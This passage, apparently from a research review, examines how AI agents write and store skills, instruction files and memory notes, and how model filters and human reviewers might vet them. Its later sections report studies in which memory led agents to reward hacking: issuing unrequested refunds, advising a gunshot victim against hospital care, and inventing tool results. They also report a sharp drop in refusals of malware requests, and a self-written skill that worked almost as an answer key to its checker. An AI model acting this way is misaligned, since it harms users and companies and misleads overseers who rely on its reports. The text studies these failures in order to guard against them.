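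The gains were largest where the skill contained specialist knowledge. One task was to use records of water flow to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9 percent of the time. With the curated skill, which named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the functions that calculate it, they succeeded 68.5 percent of the time. A model might never have found that distribution by rereading its own failed attempt.

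For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write skills for themselves.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the agents' own skills left them 8.1 to 11.5 points worse off than having none.

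Curated skills probably help less in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. They also took skills from the top quarter of a quality scale, and they describe the result as an optimistic scenario. Models may also have helped write some of the curated skills, because reviewers checked that people had written the task instructions, but contributors could take skills from public repositories.

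People can also write too much. Skills of standard length raised success by 21.5 points and the longest ones by only 0.7, though just five tasks had skills that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the curated skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54, so chance could explain any one of these drops. But when Li and colleagues read the runs, they repeatedly found that the agent had abandoned a simpler approach that would have worked in favor of the skill's method, which was correct but too heavy for the task.

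### Whether the agents' own skills came from priors

The results come close to measuring notes drawn from the model's prior knowledge alone, because the agents wrote their skills largely without attempting the tasks. In the first session, the agent read the task, could look around its environment, and was told to write reusable skills and "Do not solve the task directly". A new session then attempted the task with those skills. The agent writing the skills therefore had no failed run or verdict from the checking program to learn from.

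The scores are still a poor measure of how good those notes were, as an audit by Li and colleagues shows. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Skills that an agent doesn't open shouldn't affect its score, yet both systems scored about 11 points lower with skills than without them. A few runs were missing, but counting them all as failures would explain only 1 to 3 points of the drop. Either the audited runs were unusual, which is possible because Li and colleagues picked cases with extreme differences, or something other than the content of the skills lowered the scores.

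With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes interfered with the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill, saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and ran out of room before it could deliver anything. Claude Code also worked at a higher effort setting than in the runs without skills, so the comparison is less exact.

The audit did find errors stated with confidence. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Two later runs used the conversion without checking it, and their answers were wrong by that factor. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The agent seems to have turned a prior expectation into advice, since three-dimensional models often use millimetres. But ten days after these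 runs, the maintainers changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, which suggests that the task was ambiguous.

The most successful self-written skill also had little to do with general knowledge. The agent had written it inside the environment where the program would check the work. The skill was close to an answer key because it listed the specific faulty parts of the app and every element the checker would inspect.

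An earlier version of the benchmark gave a much smaller loss. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills in that version and a loss of 1.3 points from self-written ones. They attribute the loss to incorrect or overly specific rules in the agents' skills. The later audit supports this for some runs, but it also found many where the rules played no part. The benefit of curated skills is about the same in both versions, but the harm from self-written ones seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

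### Models that write from experience

Models do better when they have attempts to learn from. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt training tasks in five fields. Five models then wrote skills from the records of those attempts, which showed whether each one succeeded. The researchers put each skill directly into the agent's instructions, so the agent could not overlook it, and tested it on new tasks.

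The skills raised performance in 75 percent of the 150 combinations of writer, agent and field, and lowered it in 25 percent. The average gain was about 2.3 points. In ALFWorld, performance fell in 47 percent of the combinations. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance, because each score averages only three runs.

When Huang and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures that the writer read, records with only failures produced the worst skills. This fits the airline example, where three refused certificate payments are easier to explain alongside one card payment that went through.

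The two studies used different tasks, agents and scoring, and Li and colleagues selected tasks that reward good skills, so the results don't show that people write skills seven times as well as models. Neither study asked people and models to write lessons from the same failed attempts.

### Instruction files for software projects

Programmers often give coding agents an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes a project's layout, commands and conventions. According to the AGENTS.md format's site, more than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added such files. Each agent attempted the tasks with the developers' file, with a file it had generated by reading the project, and with no file.

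Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percent and the generated files lowered it by an average of 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple testing. On a second set of 300 tasks, where only generated files were available, they lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent.

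It is also uncertain who wrote the developers' files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these files differed from the generated ones and concluded that people had probably written or edited the developers' files. Some may still have started as a model's draft.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. By contrast, the agents that Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied often disregarded their lessons, perhaps because vague advice is harder to follow than an instruction like "use uv". Following the files also led agents to run more tests and read more files, and generated files increased costs by 20 to 23 percent. Most generated files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

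*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) offers a reason for the small effect. It reports 288 runs with Claude and Codex, some with the project's full instruction file, some with shorter files that the agent could look up, and some with neither. It found no effect on correctness, but with 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for Codex, it could rule out only effects larger than about 10 and 15 points, respectively. In the failed runs, the agents had usually known enough about the project but had written faulty code, so even a perfectly accurate note would not have helped. The paper also cites another 2026 study in which instruction files made agents faster and reduced their output, so the effect on cost isn't settled.

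The contrast with the flood task suggests that people's notes help most when they contain a fact or method that the agent lacks and can't easily look up, such as an airline's unpublished payment rule. A reminder to read error messages carefully probably helps less.

### Corrections from people, explanations from a model

A person who corrects an agent supplies less than a full note. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, tested this division of labour with questions that already had correct answers, or labels. Their aim was to give the model new information so that its critiques would not just repeat its existing biases. The system builds its memory as follows:

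1. One model answers a training question.
2. A second role, the critic, sees the question, the model's answer and the correct answer.
3. The critic first restates the correct answer and says whether the model was right.
4. It then explains this particular case, and adds a general point that might help with similar questions.
5. The program stores the critique. For a new question, it retrieves the five most similar training questions with their critiques. It can also summarise all the critiques into one list of advice, which is closer to the lessons discussed so far.

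Hassell and colleagues added the third step because critics' explanations sometimes still supported their own wrong view after they had seen the correct answer. They report that restating the correct answer first made the critiques noticeably better.

In one example, a model wrongly answered that stopping a short course of a stomach medicine makes symptoms rebound. The critic used the label to correct the answer, but the general lesson it drew was not useful. It said only that treatments may sometimes be wrongly blamed for rebound effects and that each class of medicine is different.

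Hassell and colleagues measured what the critiques added by also testing the models with the same retrieved questions and correct answers but no critiques. On four datasets of questions about individual users' tastes, such as which games or films they would choose, critiques raised accuracy by an average of about 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.5 points for o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly on one of the datasets. These averages use the form of critique that worked best on each dataset. With retrieved critiques alone, the average gains are 2.9 and 1.8 points.

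Results on factual questions ranged from large gains to large losses. Mixtral 8x22B improved from 60.8 to 85.6 percent at ranking lists by several conditions when o4-mini wrote the critiques. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.4 to 46.4 percent on medical statements when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The critic had the correct answer in both cases.

The summarised advice usually did worse than critiques of individual cases. On the ranking task, o4-mini scored 87.6 percent without memory and 69.6 percent with the summary. Hassell and colleagues suspect that such summaries are too general or full of correct but uninformative statements.

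A more specific correction may leave less room for error. If the airline employee only marks the attempt as wrong, the model can still attribute the failure to the order of the steps, but if she marks the payment method as wrong, the model has to explain why that method was wrong. Hassell and colleagues didn't compare more and less specific corrections, and their labels came from existing datasets, not from people watching an agent at work. An employee might give wrong or inconsistent labels, particularly when several answers are acceptable.

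### What approval looks like in products

Several products give people control over an agent's notes without requiring human approval first. Copilot's memories and Zep's skills, for example, go into use without it by default, and project owners can review or delete Copilot's memories only afterwards.

Developers have more chance to intervene with instruction files. Many coding agents have a built-in command that reads the project and drafts the file as ordinary text, which a developer can edit or delete. But Claude Code, for example, loads the file automatically in every session, whether or not anyone has read it closely.

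In all of these cases, a wrong note can influence the agent before a person sees it. Requiring a person to approve notes first would prevent that, but useful notes would then wait until somebody had time to review them.

SkillsBench gives an idea of how much work thorough approval takes. Volunteers submitted 400 tasks with accompanying skills. Automated checks came first, including one for skills that gave away the solution. A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each remaining submission and ran agents with and without the skills. Of the 400 submissions, 87 (22 percent) passed. A short lesson would take less time to review than a whole task, but the maintainers relied on trial runs as well as reading.

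In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that curating skills by hand takes too much expertise to keep up with the variety of tasks agents face. They instead train a small model to add, change and delete skills, and reward it when an agent does better on later tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success on ALFWorld was 47.9 percent without memory, 53.1 percent with an untrained curator and 61.2 percent with the trained one. When the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro curated the skills without this training, success was 50.7 percent. They did not test human curators, so the results support the training method but don't show that people can't keep up.

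### Why good writing is not evidence for approval

Better results from human-written notes do not show that human approval of model-written notes works. The person who wrote the flood skill supplied a method that the agent lacked. Someone reviewing a bad draft on flood risk can supply that method only if they already know it, notice that it is missing and are allowed to do more than reject the draft.

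No controlled trial appears to have isolated the effect of human approval. Such a trial would give one group of agents a full set of model-written lessons, a second group only the lessons that people approved, and a third group a random selection of the same size as the approved set, because a smaller memory can help by itself. The closest evidence comes from the developers' files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which developers had at least chosen to keep. But those files were different texts from the generated ones, and the study didn't compare a draft with the version that a developer had approved.

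In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, correcting a wrong lesson seemed to help more than removing it, though the difference could be chance. Letting people edit notes, for example by changing "reorder the steps and retry" to "use a credit card", might therefore help more than only letting them reject notes.

### Judging a note by how it reads

Huang and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell good skills from bad ones by their text. They took 151 pairs of skills that had produced different results for the same agent and field, and asked GPT-5.4 to choose the better skill in each pair. It was right 46.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the results differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8 percent of the time.

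The second figure may rest on very few pairs. It could mean 3 out of 19, for example, and pairs that share a skill are not independent. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the model could stand in for human readers. An experienced programmer might recognise empty advice that impresses a model, but a hurried approver who sees only the text faces the same task as the model and may also reward confident prose.

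In one pair of skills for spreadsheet tasks, the better one explained that some programs don't calculate formulas, so the agent should work out the values and write those into the cells. The worse one gave general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". Such advice is hard to object to, which may be why a reader approves it.

Better questions helped. From pairs like these, Huang and colleagues derived three criteria:

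- whether the skill explains how a failure comes about
- whether it gives specific actions
- whether it lists risky actions to avoid

With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 73.8 percent of the pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have developed and selected the criteria using the same pairs. But the criteria also have some independent support, since giving them to models writing new skills improved results in all nine combinations tested, by an average of 1.55 points. A list of conventional qualities, such as clarity, completeness and tone, lowered results in six of the nine.

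People who approve notes could use the same three questions, although nobody has tested whether this helps them. Even then, a note can be specific and still wrong. The advice to convert millimetres would have done well on at least two of the criteria, because it named a danger and an exact action. To find that kind of mistake, an approver needs to see the run that the note came from, the relevant rule or the data.

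### One wrong note in twenty-eight

Approval becomes harder when a model has already removed most of the errors. Given 100 drafts, the two reviewers in EDV would store 68 notes, of which 2.4 would be wrong. A person who then reads those notes would encounter about one error in every 28, and the chance of reading 50 in a row without an error is about 17 percent.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. These rates don't apply to reading notes, which is a different task, but an approver who has just accepted 40 good notes has a similar reason to expect the next one to be good.

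A label such as "approved by two models" may also make the person reviewing a note less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments showed it was wrong.

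The table uses invented error rates to show what different reviewers would add to the model filter. The attentive reviewer catches 70 percent of wrong notes and rejects 5 percent of correct ones. The tired reviewer catches 20 percent of wrong notes and rejects 1 percent of correct ones.

| Review after the model filter | Correct notes stored | Wrong notes stored | Gate precision |
|---|---|---|---|
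| None, or a person who approves everything | 65.6 | 2.4 | 96.5% |
| Tired reviewer | 64.9 | 1.9 | 97.1% |
| Attentive reviewer | 62.3 | 0.7 | 98.9% |

After the filter, the attentive reviewer rejects 1.7 wrong notes and 3.3 correct ones, so about two thirds of the notes she rejects are fine. If she read the unfiltered drafts with the same error rates, she would reject 14 wrong notes and 4 correct ones, so most of her rejections would be right. She would read about 7 notes for each error she caught, compared with 40 after the filter.

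The models should still read the drafts before people do. If the error rates stayed the same, reversing the order would leave the same numbers of correct and wrong notes in memory, but the person would have to read 100 drafts instead of 68. People shouldn't replace the models either, because the attentive reviewer alone would store 76 correct notes and 6 wrong ones, a precision of about 93 percent. But a person who reads after a good filter has to read many sound notes for each wrong one she stops. At two minutes a note, 68 notes take more than two hours.

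Approval rates can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. A perfect reviewer would approve 96.5 percent of the filtered notes and someone clicking without reading would approve all of them, a difference of only two or three notes in a batch of 68. An organisation could learn more by mixing in notes it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert, but the planted notes would have to be kept out of the agent's memory even if the reviewer approved them.

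Who approves a note matters at least as much as whether anyone does. Even a careful approver who doesn't know the airline's payment rule may find the story about step order as convincing as the model did. The human's error would then be correlated with the model's.

### Reading by risk or by sample

Someone who favours human review could reply that nobody has to read every note. People could read only those that might do serious damage. The expected benefit of reading a note, measured in money for example, is roughly

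B = p × d × h − (1 − p) × f × v − t

Here p is the chance that the note is wrong, d is the chance that the reader notices the error, and h is the harm a wrong note would do. The chance that the reader rejects a correct note is f, the value lost by rejecting it is v, and the value of the reader's time is t.

With the attentive reviewer and the filtered notes, p is 0.035 and d is 0.7. If a wrong note about refunds would cost the airline $2,000, reading a refund note prevents an expected loss of about $49. If a wrong note about date formats would cost $20, reading one prevents an expected loss of about 49 cents. A refund note may well be worth two minutes of an employee's time, provided that correct refund notes aren't too valuable to lose, but a date-format note isn't. The same reasoning applies to notes about deleting data or sending messages to customers, and to notes that depend on human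 judgement about what the agent should value.

Checking a sample of notes is a weak way to remove errors, but it can show whether the filter is getting worse. If a person carefully checks 20 of the 68 notes, about half the time the sample will contain none of the wrong ones, and any errors among the other 48 will stay in memory. But if a batch usually has one wrong note in 28 and a sample of 20 has five, something has changed. Showing that fewer than 5 percent of notes are wrong takes a larger sample of 59 notes, all correct, as in the falsification tests.

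A person can combine the two methods by reading all the notes about payments and a random selection of the rest. The random selection also helps catch risky notes that the program or model sorting them has missed. For example, the note "Skip the confirmation message when the customer seems sure" doesn't mention money, but it could lead an agent to change bookings without customers' agreement. Sorting notes by the actions they could lead to would catch this one more reliably than searching for words such as "refund".

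## Lessons about goals and values

An agent might write the note "Skip the confirmation message when the customer seems sure" after accurately observing that such customers never changed their minds. The note is still bad advice if the airline wants every customer to confirm. The logs won't show what the airline wants unless somebody has written it down, so a check that only compares notes with the facts could approve this one.

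### Facts, strategies and aims

Ding and colleagues sort stored items by whether they serve as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. For lessons, a simpler division is enough:

- A factual lesson states how something works, such as "This call needs a date."
- A strategic lesson recommends a means to an end, such as "Refunds raise ratings, so offer them early."
- A normative lesson states what to aim at, such as "Finishing matters more than asking."

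The refund note combines a fact with advice that depends on an unstated aim. Refunds may raise ratings, but an agent should offer them early only if the company thinks higher ratings are worth the cost. The finishing note states only an aim. Records could show that users give up when an agent asks too many questions, but not how much they mind an unwanted action. The right answer also depends on the task, because guessing is acceptable when an agent renames photos but not when it deletes them.

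Suppose all three notes are wrong. The call works without a date, the company wants refunds only for faulty goods, and the user wants the agent to ask before it does anything irreversible.

| Check | "This call needs a date" | "Refunds raise ratings, so offer them early" | "Finishing matters more than asking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result or trial run | Catches it, because the call succeeds without a date | Misses it if the score counts only ratings | Misses it unless somebody has written a rule about when to ask |
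| Different model | Catches it with the documentation or a log of a successful call | Can catch it with the refund policy | Can catch it with the user's instructions, or if it gives more weight to asking |
| Debate | Adds little to a single reviewer | Can catch it if one critic brings up the cost and the others listen | Can produce reasons to ask, but can't settle what the user prefers |
| Human review | Catches it if the person knows the system | Catches it if the person knows what refunds are for | Catches it if the person is the user or can speak for the user |

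These entries are based on reasoning rather than measurements. Tests of EDV, FGSE and MAR measured task success, and in some cases wrong or harmful lessons, but gave no separate figures for notes about aims. EDV's reviewers would probably approve the claim about ratings, because they approve lessons that the logs support, and the logs would strongly support this one.

### How memory changed agents' behaviour

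In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether memory can make an agent less safe while the model's weights stay the same. Misevolution is their term for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself.

In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. It solved 23 problems before this and 30 afterwards. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 159 of them without the stored strategies and 87 with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

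The strategies came from ordinary software problems, so a reviewer who read them one by one might have found nothing to reject. But the strategies may not explain the whole drop in refusals. The prompt that contained them also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes, while the comparison prompt was a single sentence. The researchers didn't test irrelevant text of the same length. In a test of a different memory system, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3 percent of the requests without memory and 11.9 percent with it.

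In another experiment, similar to the refund note example, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of three successful and three failed interactions, followed by a new request. The instructions defined success as a high user satisfaction score, which meant at least 90 out of 100 in the published examples.

In one customer service case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory listed a 99.5 percent success rate for refunds and 2 percent for explaining the policy. When a user asked what the exchange policy was, the model issued a full refund. In a medical case, it told a user with a gunshot wound to the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because earlier users had given low ratings when told to go to hospital.

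The table shows how many of the ten responses in each area Gemini 2.5 Pro judged unsafe in one of three runs.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
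| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Without memory, no model gave an unsafe response. The researchers call the failure deployment-time reward hacking, meaning the agent pursues the score at the expense of what users or the company need. They suggest that models resist more when the stakes are high because their safety training then has a stronger effect. The finance results fit this explanation, but every model failed at least six of the ten medical cases.

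The figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves and gave the harmful action an almost perfect record. All seven models are also more than a year old.

In a simulation, a Qwen2.5-72B agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of customer service. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to that event, but they appear to describe a single run. In addition, the published instructions for the simulated customer who gives the ratings are about a sales representative rather than a customer service agent, and they reward lying, so it is unclear what earned a high rating in this run.

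In a smaller experiment that is closer to the case of the finishing note, researchers gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 22 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. For GPT-4.1, the number rose from 18 to 21. Three extra cases in 30 could easily be chance, but examples of completed plans might make an agent more likely to produce an answer even if it has to invent one.

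To counter this, Shao and colleagues told agents that memories were only for reference and that they had to decide independently, and added warnings suited to the task. The coding agent's refusals rose from 87 to 107 of 160, which recovered less than a third of the lost refusals. The average unsafe rate in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The coding agent still solved 30 of the 50 software problems, so the remedy did not visibly reduce its performance there.

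### Preferences that spread or grow stronger

A stored preference can affect decisions that have nothing to do with it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about costs. They measured whether these memories led to worse settings in tool calls where the traits were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios, the eight models chose worse settings 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories.

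The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. Checking only whether a memory is true would not solve it either, because a memory that a user is impatient may be accurate and still cause the problem.

Repeated summarising can also turn a mild preference into a strong one, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. "Prefers morning flights", for example, might become "wants morning flights" and later "never book afternoon flights". The paper proposes comparing the current memory with a ledger of trusted records. A program would convert both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure the distance between them. But a small change in wording, such as a lost "not", might reverse an aim while barely changing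 the distance.

Values seem fairly stable in some simulated conversations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned values to simulated people and compared their first two conversations with their full history. With GPT-4o, the most stable model, 1.9 percent of them shifted on the strict measure. The study doesn't cover notes that an agent writes and later reads, and none of these three works measures whether an agent's own notes about aims spread or grow stronger over time.

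### When a check shares the assumption

A check can remove a prior from a lesson only if the checker has evidence against the prior or doesn't share it. Evidence about the note on dates is easy to get. Evidence against the note on finishing tasks would have to come from an instruction or complaint by someone entitled to decide. If the logs contain neither, only a checker that gives more weight to asking than the writer did will reject the note. Several models that all prefer finished tasks can debate the note and still approve it.

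A bad lesson, such as the one about skipping the confirmation, can even score well on performance tests. In an invented example, customers rate conversations from 0 to 1, and early refunds raise the average from 0.70 to 0.95. That gain of 0.25 would far exceed the 0.03 that FGSE's commit rule requires. Testing the lesson's scope wouldn't help either, because nearly every customer likes a refund, and a shortcut that works more widely does better on such a test.

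If the verifier instead gave 0 to every conversation with a refund outside the company's policy, the same lesson could lower the average by as much as 0.70. Only the definition of success would differ between the two tests, not the customers' behaviour. A performance test therefore passes any lesson that raises the score, even by means the test's designers would reject, unless the verifier penalises those means.

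### Writing the policy as a test

One reply is that a company can turn its policy into tests. This works well when the policy covers something a program can detect, such as an unrequested refund or the security violations that FGSE's verifier penalised.

Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on a changed memory before the agent uses it. They didn't try using such tests to block a changed memory, but their results suggest that the tests would detect large changes in behavior. The 160 malicious requests would have revealed the drop in refusals even if none of the stored strategies looked dangerous.

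Gradual changes are harder to detect. If each of 45 notes lowered the refusal rate by one percentage point, each would remove fewer than two refusals in 160, a drop that could be due to chance. The program should therefore compare the agent with a version that has no memory, as well as with one that lacks only the newest note.

Written rules also have gaps. An agent that isn't allowed to offer refunds could ask every customer whether they would like to request one. A rule to ask before deleting anything doesn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong people. When nobody can write a suitable rule, a model may have to judge the results instead. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, that approach let more harmful lessons through.

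### Reviewers with different values

Models trained on different principles might disagree about aims and so catch each other's bad notes. In the table of unsafe responses, GPT-5 gave none in sales, while every other model gave at least seven. This gives the idea some support, although the table shows how models acted and not how they would review a note.

In customer service, however, all seven models failed at least eight of the ten cases, so any two of them failed at least six of the same cases. The developer is also a poor guide to which models fail alike. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed all ten sales cases, and its GPT-5 failed none. Models from different companies share many factual errors, and they may also share a tendency to please the user.

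Giving a judge a clear standard may matter more than giving it different values from the agent's. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 40 of its own responses and marked 39 as unsafe, while human judges marked all 40. The judge had the same weights as the agent, but its instructions were to decide whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and they gave an unreasonable refund as an example. However, it was judging actions, and a memory note about early refunds may look more reasonable than a refund for someone who only asked a question.

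Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. A gate could send the disputed note to a person and keep it out of memory until they review it. The agent would still have its original instructions in the meantime.

### People as judges of aims

People can decide what an agent should aim for, and a user's answer can settle whether finishing a task matters more than asking. But the result depends on which people decide and what question they answer. In the refund cases, customer ratings, which are also human judgments, would have encouraged the wrong behaviour, because a customer who rates a refund highly is expressing satisfaction rather than approving a company policy.

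Ratings can also leave out the people who suffered most. In the medical memory, users who went to hospital for a false alarm gave low scores, but Shao and colleagues point out that patients seriously harmed by a misdiagnosis may never leave feedback.

The reviewer therefore needs authority over the aim as well as knowledge of the facts. Ding and colleagues separate where a stored item came from from its authority, which is what permits it to influence an action. A gate could apply this distinction without any assessment of values. It would hold back any note about aims that cites only the agent's own experience, and send it to the user or manager entitled to decide. Reviewers are also less likely to tire if such notes are rare.

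The gate would first have to detect these notes. The deployment checklist by Shao and colleagues calls for human review of any attempt to change an agent's fundamental goals or safety constraints, but "offer refunds early" doesn't mention a goal. A program could require all advice to include its purpose, so the note would become "To raise ratings, offer refunds early." A manager could then object to the purpose. The coding agent's strategies would probably still pass, because nobody would object to fixing bugs.
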